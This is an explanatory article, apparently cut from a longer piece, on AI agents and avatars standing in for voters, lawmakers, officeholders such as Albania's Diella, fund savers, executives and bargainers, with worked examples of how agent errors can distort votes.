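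A mediating model drafted four statements, each agent judged how well each one reflected its lawmaker's position, and the model revised the best one over five rounds. Gudiño-Rosero divided each party's lawmakers into factions according to how they had voted in parliament. A statement counted as covering a faction if that faction's agents gave it an average score of at least 3.75 out of 5. He compared the share of factions covered by the drafts with the share covered by the party's own press release.

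| Party | Proposals on which the agents' statements clearly covered more factions |
|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 |

For example, The Centre opposed a proposed climate fund in its press release, citing the cost and existing climate spending. The agents also opposed the fund in their statement, but added concerns about centralisation and pressure on the cantons, Switzerland's regional governments.

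These results don't show that the agents speak for a party better than its press office does. The same agents supplied the positions and judged the statements, and a press release is partly meant to make the party look united. Gudiño-Rosero also warns that a statement mentioning every faction's concerns may hide disagreements that voters would want to know about. When he based the ratings on transcripts of lawmakers' speeches instead of the databases of their earlier records, the Liberals' result fell to 3 of 7.

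The agents were also less reliable for some parties than for others. Gudiño-Rosero compared the agents' ratings of press releases with ratings based on the same lawmakers' later speeches. The correlation was 0.68 for the Social Democrats but only 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's Party. He suggests that conservative views may be more varied, or that left-wing politicians state more explicitly what they want done. He can't rule out a bias in the model's training data.

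### When mistakes decide the result

An accuracy gap between two sides can reverse a vote even when the agents' average accuracy looks acceptable. Suppose 52 per cent of the public would vote Yes and 48 per cent No, and everyone sends an agent that votes correctly 70 per cent of the time. The expected Yes share is

0.52 × 0.70 + 0.48 × 0.30 = 50.8 per cent.

On average, the errors shrink the lead but don't reverse it. If they are independent, the wrong side would win nearly 30 per cent of the time with 1,000 voters, about 4 per cent with 10,000, and almost never with 100,000.

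Now suppose that agents match Yes voters 65 per cent of the time and No voters 75 per cent of the time. Average accuracy is still about 70 per cent, but the expected Yes share becomes

0.52 × 0.65 + 0.48 × 0.25 = 45.8 per cent.

The Yes side now loses, and a larger electorate makes the wrong result more certain. Such a gap in accuracy is quite plausible, since the Brazilian study also found that every model was more accurate for left-wing volunteers than for conservatives. A developer who published only the average accuracy would hide the gap.

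Agents can also make the same mistake together, for instance by misreading a proposal. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. If each of *N* agents is right with probability *p*, and *ρ* is the average correlation between their results, the variance of the share that is right is

*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

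As *N* grows, the variance approaches 0 if *ρ* is 0, but never falls below *p*(1 − *p*)/10 if *ρ* is 0.1. A million agents with a *ρ* of 0.1 are therefore no more dependable than ten independent ones.

Using several companies' models may not make agents' errors much less alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to share errors, as were models from the same developer. Predicting events is different from predicting a person, and good information about each principal should make agents' errors less alike. But the opinions of outside agents on Habermolt were as uniform as those of the platform's own agents, which is a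 reason for caution.

The voting rule can limit the effect of inaccurate simulations on the outcome. Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras (2024), in *Generative AI voting*, simulated voters in real elections using models that are now old. The simulations agreed with the voters' choices 84.5 per cent of the time in two-way American presidential races, but less than 6 per cent of the time in the Swiss town of Aarau, where residents chose among many local projects. Yet the simulated winning projects matched the real ones much more closely than the simulated ballots matched the real ballots. Proportional rules reproduced the real outcome better than funding the most popular projects, even after the researchers adjusted for the number of winners. One such rule, the method of equal shares, gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it together. A yes-or-no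 vote on the street closure lacks this protection, because the street either closes or stays open.

Agents also have to be compared with the alternative, which is often no vote at all. In *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025), some projects that would have lost because of abstentions still won when AI stand-ins voted for the abstainers. *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (2025) examined groups that vote repeatedly under rules meant to share out influence over time. Absent members went longer without getting a result they wanted. Artificial delegates usually restored fairness to about its level under full turnout.

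Whether agents help depends on who is absent. Suppose 520 of 1,000 residents want the street closed, but only 400 vote, and 180 of them (45 per cent) vote Yes. If agents vote for everyone else, correctly representing 65 per cent of absent supporters and 75 per cent of absent opponents, the total Yes share rises to 46.6 per cent. This is closer to the 52 per cent of residents who want the closure, but the street still stays open. If the 400 voters had been representative, 208 would have voted Yes and the street would have closed without agents. Adding the same agents would have cut the Yes share to 48.3 per cent and kept the street open.

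## Avatars of politicians and officeholders

Politicians, like voters, have begun to use avatars as stand-ins, mostly to speak to the public. In 2024 a British businessman asked people to elect an avatar called AI Steve. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister gave another, called Diella, the title of minister. In every case, a human held the real power, or would have held it if the avatar had been elected.

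| Avatar | Who is behind it | What it decided | Who could overrule it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMX AI | Anwar Ibrahim, prime minister of Malaysia | Nothing known | Anwar | In preparation in July 2026 |
| Avatar of Erion Veliaj | Veliaj, the detained mayor of Tirana | Nothing, though it delivered a pledge | Veliaj, and the city council on spending | Appeared on Instagram in October 2026 |
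| AI Steve | Steve Endacott, a British businessman | Nothing | Endacott | Lost with 179 votes |
| Diella | AKSHI, Albania's digital government agency | No known contract award | Prime Minister Edi Rama | Still has its title |

### Speaking for a living politician

In July 2026 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, was preparing to launch an AI version of himself called PMX AI ("PMX" is short for "tenth prime minister"). According to *Премьер Малайзии клонирует себя в искусственном интеллекте* (Черненко, 2026), the avatar would both promote government services and campaign for the government.

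It is hard for one avatar to both provide a public service and promote a politician properly. If a pensioner asks how to claim a fuel subsidy, officials can check the avatar's answer against the rules. But if the answer also praises the government for the subsidy, the pensioner has received campaign material from what looks like a public service. A prime minister can limit the topics an avatar discusses and have staff read the records afterwards, but nobody can approve every reply before it is sent, so a wrong answer about the subsidy might reach thousands of people before anyone noticed.

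A recorded video avoids this problem, because someone can check every word before releasing it. Erion Veliaj, the mayor of Tirana, Albania's capital, used one in October 2026 while in pre-trial detention over allegations of corruption and money laundering. IBTimes UK's *Albanian Mayor Leads From Prison With Help From an AI Avatar* (2026) describes an Instagram video in which a digital Veliaj, speaking in front of the Albanian and municipal flags, calls his detention "hostage-taking" and pledges free school lunches. Instagram labelled the video as AI content, and Albanians disagreed about whether he should have used it.

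The government had already tried to dismiss Veliaj for being away from duty for more than three months, and the president had called an early election in Tirana. Veliaj appealed to the Constitutional Court and won, Tirana Times reported. In July 2026 the same court ordered a new review of his detention. According to Gazeta Tema's *Court orders new review of Tirana mayor's detention* (2026), the decision referred to the right of Tirana's voters to be governed by the person they elected.

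An avatar does little for that right. It lets a detained mayor campaign, but someone still has to run the city and budget for school lunches while he is detained. Instagram labels the video's images as AI-generated, but viewers can't tell whether Veliaj wrote the script or even approved it.

Sweden had its own debate about lawmakers and chatbots in October 2026. In *AI arrives in Parliament*, Sandle (2026) expects similar debates in Canada and elsewhere, and thinks the challenge is to adopt the technology while keeping public confidence in democratic processes. A chatbot that speaks for a member of parliament has an advantage over a resident's delegate agent because the member has a long public record. It can report how the member voted on a past bill and link to the vote. It can only predict the member's position on a bill that parliament has not yet debated, and constituents may mistake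 the prediction for a promise. Such predictions may also be more accurate for some parties than others, as they were for Gudiño-Rosero's simulated Swiss lawmakers.

### AI Steve

Steve Endacott stood as an independent in Brighton Pavilion at the July 2024 UK general election. He chaired Neural Voice, the company whose technology ran AI Steve, an avatar with his first name and likeness. Voters could talk to the avatar online at any hour, and the software was supposed to turn their suggestions into policies. Local volunteers called validators would then score the policies, and Endacott promised to follow the results in Parliament.

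AI Steve was therefore only partly a copy of Endacott. It had his face, but its policies were meant to come from constituents, much like a continuous opinion poll, so reproducing his own opinions closely would have been a fault.

It received 179 votes, about 0.3 per cent of the total, and came last. The result is weak evidence about whether people would accept an AI politician, because independents without a local following usually do badly in British elections, and anyone who read about the campaign could learn that a human would take the seat.

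If Endacott had won, he would have voted in the House of Commons himself. British law could not have forced him to obey the validators, because members of Parliament are free to break their promises. Voters who objected would normally have had to wait for the next election. The system would have been a decision aid whose advice he had promised to take, despite the publicity about an AI candidate.

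### Why a human name stands behind each avatar

Endacott had little choice under the law. A candidate for the British parliament must be at least 18, hold British, Irish or qualifying Commonwealth citizenship, and consent to the nomination in writing. Software has no age or nationality, and nobody would accept its signature. Earlier chatbot candidates met the same obstacle. *Could AI replace politicians?* (Lechterman, 2025) mentions Alisa, which challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2017, and Sam, which campaigned in New Zealand, neither of which appeared on a ballot.

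Albania's constitution also sets conditions for appointed office. Ministers must be eligible to sit in parliament, which is open only to adult citizens. In January 2019, then-President Ilir Meta refused to appoint Gent Cakaj, Rama's choice for foreign minister, citing security concerns. The Constitutional Court later sided with Meta. Exit News' *Constitutional Court Upholds President's Refusal to Appoint Foreign Minister* reports that the court ruled that the prime minister, parliament and president share responsibility for appointing ministers, and that appointments should ensure ministers have the constitutional qualities the job requires.

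A parliament could amend rules on age and citizenship, but much of what happens after an appointment also assumes that the officeholder is a person. Parliament can question a minister, a prime minister can dismiss one, and a court can send one to prison. A chatbot has no career or liberty to lose, and its developer can relaunch it the next day under another name. Lechterman adds that people expect politicians to supervise staff, negotiate with colleagues, show genuine concern for constituents and take responsibility for their choices.

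Developers get around the eligibility rules by attaching the avatar to a person who already qualifies for office. That person provides the signature and legal powers, while the avatar attracts publicity. Because the software doesn't officially hold office, the arrangement also postpones the question of whether it could. Albania came closest to having to answer that question.

### Diella becomes a minister

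The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed Diella, whose name means "sun" in Albanian. Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal, where it responded to voice commands and issued electronic documents.

On 11 September 2025 Rama presented his new cabinet, with Diella as minister for artificial intelligence. Diella was to oversee public contracts, long a source of corruption scandals in Albania, and Rama promised that tenders would become "100 per cent" free of corruption. Arise TV's *Albania Appoints AI Bot Diella as Minister to Oversee Public Procurement* noted that the government had not explained how much human oversight Diella would have, or how it would stop people from manipulating the system.

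The legal basis was narrower than the announcement suggested. President Bajram Begaj's decree appointing Rama as prime minister made him directly responsible for Diella under Article 3, Tirana Times reported. Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly* explains that the avatar therefore used Rama's speaking time when it addressed parliament a week after the cabinet presentation. In the speech, the avatar said it was hurt at being called unconstitutional, although a chatbot can't be hurt and somebody presumably chose those words for their effect. Opposition members banged their fists on their desks during the session at which Rama presented Diella, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes.

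The opposition Democratic Party challenged the decrees in the Constitutional Court. Its members argued that having an algorithm in the cabinet undermined the separation of powers and the constitution's rules on forming a government. They also objected to giving public tasks to something that can't take responsibility for its choices. The party's parliamentary leader, Gazment Bardhi, called Diella propaganda, according to Startmag's *Why Diella, the virtual minister of Albania created with AI, ended up*.

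On 8 October 2026 a majority of the court rejected the request of 39 opposition members. Its central reasoning, according to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), was that using AI can't change the constitutional order of public powers, responsibility and accountability, and that a technological tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace those powers. Koha Jonë's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e 39 deputetëve të PD për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the court also found that the disputed provisions laid down no legal rules and created no new ministry. The court published its full decision a month after the ruling.

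The government won, but only because Diella has no powers of its own. The opposition feared that an algorithm had received a share of executive authority, and the court held that this could not have happened. If an official awarded a contract solely on Diella's authority, a losing bidder could presumably cite this decision. The decision also leaves Rama free to keep using the title, which needs no constitutional justification because it carries no power.

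### The actress whose face it uses

Diella has the face and voice of Anila Bisha, an Albanian actress with almost 40 years of experience on stage and screen. Bisha learned of Diella's appointment while watching the cabinet presentation with her family. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that in December 2024 she had agreed by contract to lend the e-Albania assistant her face and voice for one year. *Albania's AI Minister in court for impersonation* (Himara.gr) reports that the contract was with the company Aleat and ran until 31 December 2025.

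In February 2026 Bisha asked the Administrative Court in Tirana to suspend the use of her image and voice until its final ruling, and claimed €1 million in moral damages. The defendants included Rama, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and a company involved in producing the avatar. Vox News' *The government reacts after actress Anila Bisha requested the suspension of "Diella"* (2026) reports that the government accepted her right to sue but considered the claim unfounded. The judges had not yet decided the case when Startmag described it in spring 2026.

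Elton Peppo, a law lecturer at the University of Tirana, told Shehu that the dispute is mainly about personal data. Under Albanian law, a person's image and voice are personal data, and using them beyond the agreed purpose or period is a breach. Bisha's account of the contract raises both issues. Whether the purpose changed is debatable, since the government can describe the minister as an upgrade of the portal assistant. The period is simpler, because if the contract ended when she says it did, any later use of her face needed a new agreement.

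Bisha lent Diella her appearance, but nobody designed the system to judge a tender as she would, so it makes no sense to test its fidelity to her views. A delegate agent, by contrast, needs its principal's opinions to do its job, but doesn't need a face. Diella's principal is Rama, so his government decides what the avatar says, while Bisha has to live with people's reactions to it. She said strangers had addressed her as "Minister Diella" for months, and she worried about what it might say in parliament. Mark Marku, who lectures in journalism at the same university, told Shehu that people who license their image don't sell their personality along with it.

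Copying a politician without consent is a different wrong from using Bisha's likeness for Diella, because it deceives people about who is speaking. Diella's viewers knew that the government was speaking, but they might still have thought that Bisha supported it.

### The agency under investigation

In December 2025 Albania's special court for corruption and organised crime ordered house arrest for senior AKSHI officials. Prosecutors suspected them of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises findings by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reports that courts had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money. Prosecutors had charged the agency's director and deputy director, along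 with two technology company owners, but had not indicted anyone by August 2026. The tenders under suspicion did not include Diella's development.

The investigation exposes a weakness in Rama's promise, though it doesn't show that Diella is corrupt. Alfapress's Albanian summary of a *New York Times* report raises the possibility that someone could give an AI minister inaccurate data or program it to ignore certain evidence of corruption. Lechterman lists freedom from the desire for money, power or glory among the attractions of chatbot politicians, but the people who configure and maintain the software may still have those desires. A bribe that changes one setting could affect thousands of tenders.

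Even an honest system might have missed much of what prosecutors allege. Tirana Times reports that, according to prosecutors, the suspects used violence and intimidation to make rival companies withdraw appeals and complaints about AKSHI tenders, including complaints that could have changed the ranking of the bids. The paperwork left for the software to score would show a valid winner and no objections. The software could detect more if it were designed to search for patterns across many tenders, such as companies that repeatedly appeal and then withdraw. Investigators independent of the agency would still have to examine any suspicious pattern.

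Supporters can reasonably reply that the investigation went ahead. A Dr Hoxhaj, quoted in the same summary, said that the government had not interfered and that exposing the accused showed some willingness to confront corruption. But prosecutors and courts deserve the credit for that. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that Diella detected any of the alleged corruption.

### What Diella does in procurement now

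As of late 2026, there is no public evidence that Diella awards contracts or evaluates bids. In February, Shehu described it as still technically a chatbot, and the IT expert Besmir Semanaj told her that nothing public showed it had become an autonomous decision-maker. In August, the government still described Diella's work on tenders as a future task. It had promised that Diella's decisions would be open to audit but had not fully explained how oversight would work.

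In November Rama made two statements that are hard to reconcile. 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* reports that he told the Peace Forum in Paris that Albania was aiming for public procurement done entirely with AI. About a week later in Tirana, he presented a new model of centralised purchasing and emphasised that humans would still make the decisions. The government's account of that event, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, also reports him saying that Albania was ready to start building the new electronic system. He described most of Diella's role in the future tense.

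Diella would draw on more than 40 public registers to fill a virtual file for each company, so businesses would no longer collect certificates before bidding. It would also supervise the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of offers. Rama announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

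The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said in 2026 that the government aimed to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. That would be two years after Diella became a minister. A United Nations agency that specialises in procurement is to give the central purchasing body six months of technical support.

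Rama also cited figures to show how far procurement had already improved. Contracts negotiated directly, without a prior announcement, made up 31 per cent of procedures in 2012 and 2.4 per cent in the most recent full year. In 2025, 23 per cent of Albanian contracts had a single bidder, compared with 32.3 per cent in the European Union. The government chose these figures, and they don't measure bribery or threats. But if they show real progress, Albania made most of it before Diella had any role in procurement.

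The two November statements are compatible if software does all the preparation and a human signs at the end. How much control the signature gives the official depends on the earlier steps. Suppose four caterers want to supply school lunches, and the software drafts a specification that requires a kitchen within ten kilometres. If only one caterer has such a kitchen, the official will have only one valid bid to choose from. A register that wrongly shows a company owes tax could also lead to that company's exclusion. Officials would therefore need to review the specification and the exclusions as well as the final ranking.

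Even the final decision could become a formality, as with councillors who defer to a simulated percentage. The pressure to defer may be stronger here, because an official who rejects the ranking of software promoted as incorruptible could face questions about favouring a friend. To test whether officials still decide for themselves, the purchasing body could give some of them the bids without the ranking and compare their choices with those of officials who saw it.

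### Would people want AI politicians?

The best-known survey on the subject predates all of these avatars except the 2017 chatbots. In early 2021, researchers at IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries how they would feel about reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. In Europe, 51 per cent were in favour, as were about 75 per cent of respondents in China. In the United States, 60 per cent were opposed, as were 69 per cent in the United Kingdom.

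The question combined two proposals, so someone who wanted fewer politicians could answer yes without caring much about the AI. It also did not mention who would control the system or how voters could remove it. The same university had asked Europeans in 2019 whether they would prefer an AI to make important decisions about running their country, and only about a quarter said yes. Opinion may have changed, but the difference in wording is large enough to explain much of the gap. Both surveys were done before ChatGPT, when few respondents had talked to a capable chatbot.

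Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University, describes three possible futures for AI in politics. In the first, chatbots replace individual politicians. He considers this uncertain without much better technology or a more radical rethinking of politics, because chatbots make things up, inherit biases and can't do much of a politician's job. The technology has improved a good deal since he wrote in January 2025, which weakens the first part of his argument but not the part about taking responsibility.

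In the second future, proposed by Hidalgo, citizens' own agents negotiate and write laws without politicians. Lechterman objects that the experts who design the algorithms would hold the real power. That power would need authorisation, probably through a vote, so one kind of representative might replace another. Hidalgo's open marketplace of algorithms partly answers this objection, because users could abandon a designer they distrusted. But someone would still have to write the rules by which the agents negotiate, and users couldn't change those rules by switching agents.

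In the third, which Lechterman calls algocracy, algorithms govern and humans have no part in politics. Few people have argued for this outright, and he uses it mainly to ask why human participation matters even if machines make better decisions. He prefers tools that support human judgement, such as the AI mediator in Jarrett and colleagues' experiment.

Diella doesn't fit any of the three futures. Rama has kept all of his power and given an AI system a title, which is easy to do and has few downsides for him. It could even help him, because he can blame the software if a tender goes wrong, although his opponents can fairly reply that the decree made him responsible for Diella. If the new procurement system opens in 2027 as planned, officials might come to approve whatever the software recommends, which could move Albania towards the first future without any further change of title.

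## Simulated shareholders and executives

Company meetings, unlike most public elections, rely heavily on people voting on others' behalf. Shareholders can appoint a proxy, and people who save through an investment fund usually don't vote at all, because the fund owns the shares and its manager votes for everyone. Some researchers want to give each of these savers a delegate agent. Executives have begun to use avatars to talk to staff, and in several experiments, agents have bargained for people.

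### Why fund voting is an early candidate

An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, such as the S&P 500 list of large American companies. The three biggest managers of these funds, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together cast about 29 per cent of the votes at a typical S&P 500 company, according to *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy* (Hart, Landemore and Zingales, 2026). All three have a duty to serve their savers' interests, yet they often disagree about what that requires. On 100 environmental and social proposals from 2021 to 2023, they voted the same way only 31 per cent of the time. Vanguard opposed 72 per cent of the proposals and State Street 28 per cent.

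Like tokenholders, savers have little reason to study such proposals. An investor who studies them does all the work but shares any benefit with every other investor, as Edwin Hu and two co-authors explain in *Other People's Votes* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026). Many Americans also hold index funds through a workplace pension plan with few alternatives, so they can't easily move their money.

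Since 2023 Vanguard has let some savers choose a policy for voting their portion of a fund's shares. The 2025 menu had five policies, including one that follows the board's recommendations and one that favours environmental and social proposals. Vanguard (2025) reports that about 40,000 of 2 million eligible savers took part in 2024 and 82,000 of about 4 million in 2025, or 2 per cent in both years. Participants held 9 per cent of the eligible assets in accounts directly with Vanguard. Hart and colleagues report that 40 per cent of those who made a choice left the decision to Vanguard. By early 2026 the menu covered 32 funds and about 22 million people, according to Vanguard (2026).

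The few savers who chose a policy differed by age. Among those with accounts directly at Vanguard, savers under 45 placed 42 per cent of their participating assets under the environmental and social policy, while older savers placed 17 per cent. A manager who assumes that all savers share one view will therefore misrepresent many of them.

Software is also well suited to fund voting. In the 2025 season, the savers' chosen policies applied to nearly 14,000 ballot items, too many to ask anyone about one by one. Most items need only a vote for or against, and researchers can test an agent on proposals from earlier years. The fund would still cast the votes, so nobody would have to recognise software as a voter.

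### From preferences to a fund's vote

Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) describe how this could work in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*. The fund asks savers about their background and views when they join and from time to time afterwards. Some questions are open-ended, because a saver might support climate proposals in general but make an exception for their own industry. A language model then estimates the probability that each saver would support a given proposal, and the fund weights these estimates by how much each saver has invested.

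If saver *i* has invested *s*ᵢ, that saver's weight is

*v*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ / (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ).

Let *x*ᵢ be what the fund knows about the saver's preferences, *p*ₖ the proposal, and *y*ᵢₖ = 1 a vote in favour. The estimated support for the proposal is

Σ *v*ᵢ × *P*(*y*ᵢₖ = 1 | *x*ᵢ, *p*ₖ).

The fund can use the probabilities as they are or first round each one to a vote for or against. This choice can reverse the result, as in a fund with three savers:

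| Saver | Invested | Weight | Probability of support | Weight × probability | Weight × rounded vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $40,000 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Ben | $30,000 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Carla | $30,000 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Total | $100,000 | 1 | | 0.43 | 0.70 |

Using the probabilities, estimated support is 43 per cent, and a fund that follows the majority votes against the proposal. Using rounded votes, support is 70 per cent and the fund votes in favour. If the probabilities are accurate and the three savers decide independently, a majority by holdings would support the proposal only 38 per cent of the time, so rounding gives the less likely result. The distortion does not disappear in a large fund. If a million savers each had a 55 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, rounding would show unanimous support.

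Probabilities have their own drawback, because a saver can't easily dispute one. Ana knows whether she wanted a vote in favour, but she can hardly say that 0.55 was wrong. A fund could count the probabilities and still show her whether her agent leaned for or against. It could also split its votes 43 to 57 instead of casting them all with the majority, so that a small error in the estimate would not swing the whole block.

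Participation is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. About 98 per cent of eligible savers didn't choose from Vanguard's menu, which takes less effort than an interview, so *x*ᵢ would be nearly empty for most savers. The fund could keep voting their shares as it does now, but then the agents would change little. Or it could guess their views from age and account size, but simulations built on demographic profiles alone do poorly, and these savers would not have authorised anyone to guess. Vanguard says 57 per cent of investors want to take part in voting programmes, so the agents might attract more people than the menu has, but surveys have been a poor guide to how many people take part.

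### Menus, assemblies and agents

Hart and colleagues would instead let a randomly chosen group of savers decide. ECGI's *The Investor as Citizen in a Changing Capitalist Order* describes assemblies of 100 to 150 people, chosen by a lottery that gives savers tickets in proportion to their holdings. Members would have equal votes and serve no more than one term. They would meet at least three times for at least two days, question experts and write guidelines for the fund, according to a summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, co-wrote both this plan and the proposal for AI representatives.

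Fulay and colleagues list five criteria for judging such systems. The ratings below draw on their comments and on the results from Vanguard.

| Criterion | Voting menu | Investor assembly | AI representatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflects each saver's own views | Only through a ready-made policy | Weakly, since few savers take part | Well, if savers give enough detail |
| Carries out those views accurately | Yes, within the chosen policy | Depends on who accepts the invitation | Untested, and perhaps worse for some groups |
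| Rests on informed views | Rarely | Yes | Possible in theory |
| Works cheaply for millions | Yes, but few use it | Expensive, though one assembly can guide many votes | Yes, after the first questions |
| Engages and educates savers | Little | Greatly for members, little for others | Could raise or lower interest |

Assemblies have the best evidence behind them. *Investor Democracy* (Bauer, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes one at a Dutch pension fund with more than a million members. Forty-nine randomly selected members met for three days and recommended, among other things, expanding impact investing, which puts money into projects with a social or environmental aim and may reduce pensions. The board put this to a binding vote of all members. Of those who voted, 47.9 per cent wanted to expand impact investing and 15.6 per cent wanted to stop it. The board then committed to adding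 between €300 million and €1.2 billion to these investments. Only 13,619 people voted, an even smaller share than used Vanguard's menu.

### Voting as savers would if they knew more

Fulay and colleagues suggest that agents might eventually vote as a saver would after studying a proposal properly. Before the Dutch assembly met, 23.8 per cent of members supported expanding sustainable investing and 66.7 per cent had no opinion. Three days later, 62.8 per cent supported it and 16.3 per cent had no opinion. Agents that followed members' initial views would mostly have abstained.

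The amount of return members would give up for sustainable investing barely changed, but they became less likely to reason from principles, such as never investing in a harmful company, and more likely to reason about results. An agent would have had to predict that change for each person, so asking members about their values and inferring the rest would not have been enough.

An agent that votes on informed preferences has much more discretion, because the person it represents can no longer show that it is wrong. Ana can correct an agent that is supposed to vote as she would today by saying how she would vote. But if the agent is supposed to vote as she would after three days of study, she may object only because she hasn't studied. Someone also has to choose what the imagined Ana reads and which experts she hears. The Dutch organisers had independent academics help select the speakers and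 published the talks, but a developer could make the same choices in a prompt that savers never see.

In Fulay and colleagues' terms, this would turn the agent from a delegate, which follows instructions, into something closer to a trustee, which uses its own judgement. They suggest showing savers the predicted view and letting them accept or reject it. This would restore Ana's control but require the attention the agent was meant to save. Researchers could also test such agents on real assemblies by building them from what members say beforehand and comparing their predictions with each member's final vote.

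### Pilots since the proposal

No fund is publicly known to have let simulated savers direct its votes, even in a trial. The closest test remains the class experiment that used students' agents and real shareholder proposals.

The AI systems used so far in fund voting serve the fund managers. Mayer Brown's *New Proxy Advisor Developments* (2026) reports that in January 2026 JPMorgan planned to use a platform called Proxy IQ to analyse company meetings and recommend votes to its portfolio managers. It would replace proxy advisers, the firms that sell such recommendations. The start-up Proxywise AI says in *Building a Policy-First System for Proxy Voting and Governance Analysis*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that it ran two pilots alongside its clients' existing procedures in the 2026 season. Its software applies an institution's voting policy and doesn't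 imitate savers.

American regulators seem open to more. Daly (2026), in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, encouraged investment managers to consider using AI agents that assess hundreds of proposals against a set of values. Daly directs the Securities and Exchange Commission division that oversees those managers, though he was speaking for himself. He wanted people to review the agents' output and said AI should not replace human judgement.

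Standing mandates don't need AI. Alliance Advisors describes an Exxon Mobil programme, planned for 2026, that automatically votes as the board recommends on behalf of small shareholders who sign up. It fully represents shareholders who always agree with the board, and it is much simpler than an interview.

### Doubles of executives

Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the digital currency company Circle, built an AI double of himself by giving Anthropic's Claude his interviews, public writing and internal messages. He first used it to draft text, then opened it to his more than 1,000 employees, who can consult it before they bring something to him, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). The marketing chief of the storage company Wasabi missed a board meeting and presented through a video avatar. The podcast host Lenny Rachitsky sends people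 who want advice to Lennybot, which has about 100 conversations a day. Lou Shipley, who teaches more than 500 students a year at Harvard Business School, offered his double for student meetings, but the students wanted to see him instead.

A company generally has to honour a promise if it authorised the speaker to make it, or if its own conduct reasonably led the other side to believe that it had. Whether a double's answer binds the company therefore depends little on how closely the double resembles the executive. Suppose a Circle employee asks Allaire's double whether she can hire a contractor, and it says yes. Allaire has described the double as a step before people come to him, so she should probably still ask him. But if managers routinely treated the double's replies as approval and Allaire knew about it, the company could hardly blame her for doing the same.

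A contractor who received the promise directly would have a stronger case, since outsiders can't know a company's internal rules. If Circle put the double on its website under Allaire's name and let it discuss fees, a written warning that its answers were not offers would help the company, but less so if staff usually honoured those answers. The safest arrangement is to let the double explain existing policy and send any request for money or permission to a named person.

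The Wasabi avatar raises fewer problems because it appeared in a recorded video, but the board could not question it. A director also could not normally send an avatar to vote, because American company law generally requires directors to exercise their own judgement and doesn't let them vote by proxy, although shareholders can.

### Agents that bargain

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell personal belongings for them. Each employee gave an interview of less than ten minutes and received a $100 budget. The agents then posted offers and haggled in an office chat channel without consulting anyone. One bought the employee it represented a snowboard identical to the one he already had. In total, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

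Anthropic ran the market four times, but only one run counted. In two of the others, it randomly gave some people the more capable Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. A broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

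The people represented by the weaker model didn't seem to notice. Participants rated deals by either model almost exactly 4 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred Haiku's results. The participants were volunteers from the company that makes both models, and the sums were small, but a person who sees only one agent's deals can't know what a better agent would have obtained.

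A more capable model doesn't always get better terms for the person it represents. In a simulated supply chain, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 earned buyers $2,059 per deal, while the older and much weaker GPT-4o-mini earned them $3,349. GPT-5.2 left more of the gain to the seller. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) found that the share of the bargaining range an agent kept varied about four times as much between models as between types of supplier. The choice of model therefore matters, but a model's general ability doesn't show how hard it will bargain.

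People also seem reluctant to hand over the bargaining when it would help. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 participants played bargaining games in groups of three. Depending on the game, the AI recommended moves as an adviser, commented on the player's own ideas, or played for them as a delegate. More participants preferred the adviser (44 per cent) than the delegate (19 per cent), but only access to the delegate significantly increased the group's total gain. The delegate was no more capable than the adviser. It did better because people often didn't follow the adviser's good suggestions.

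### Separate agents or a shared one

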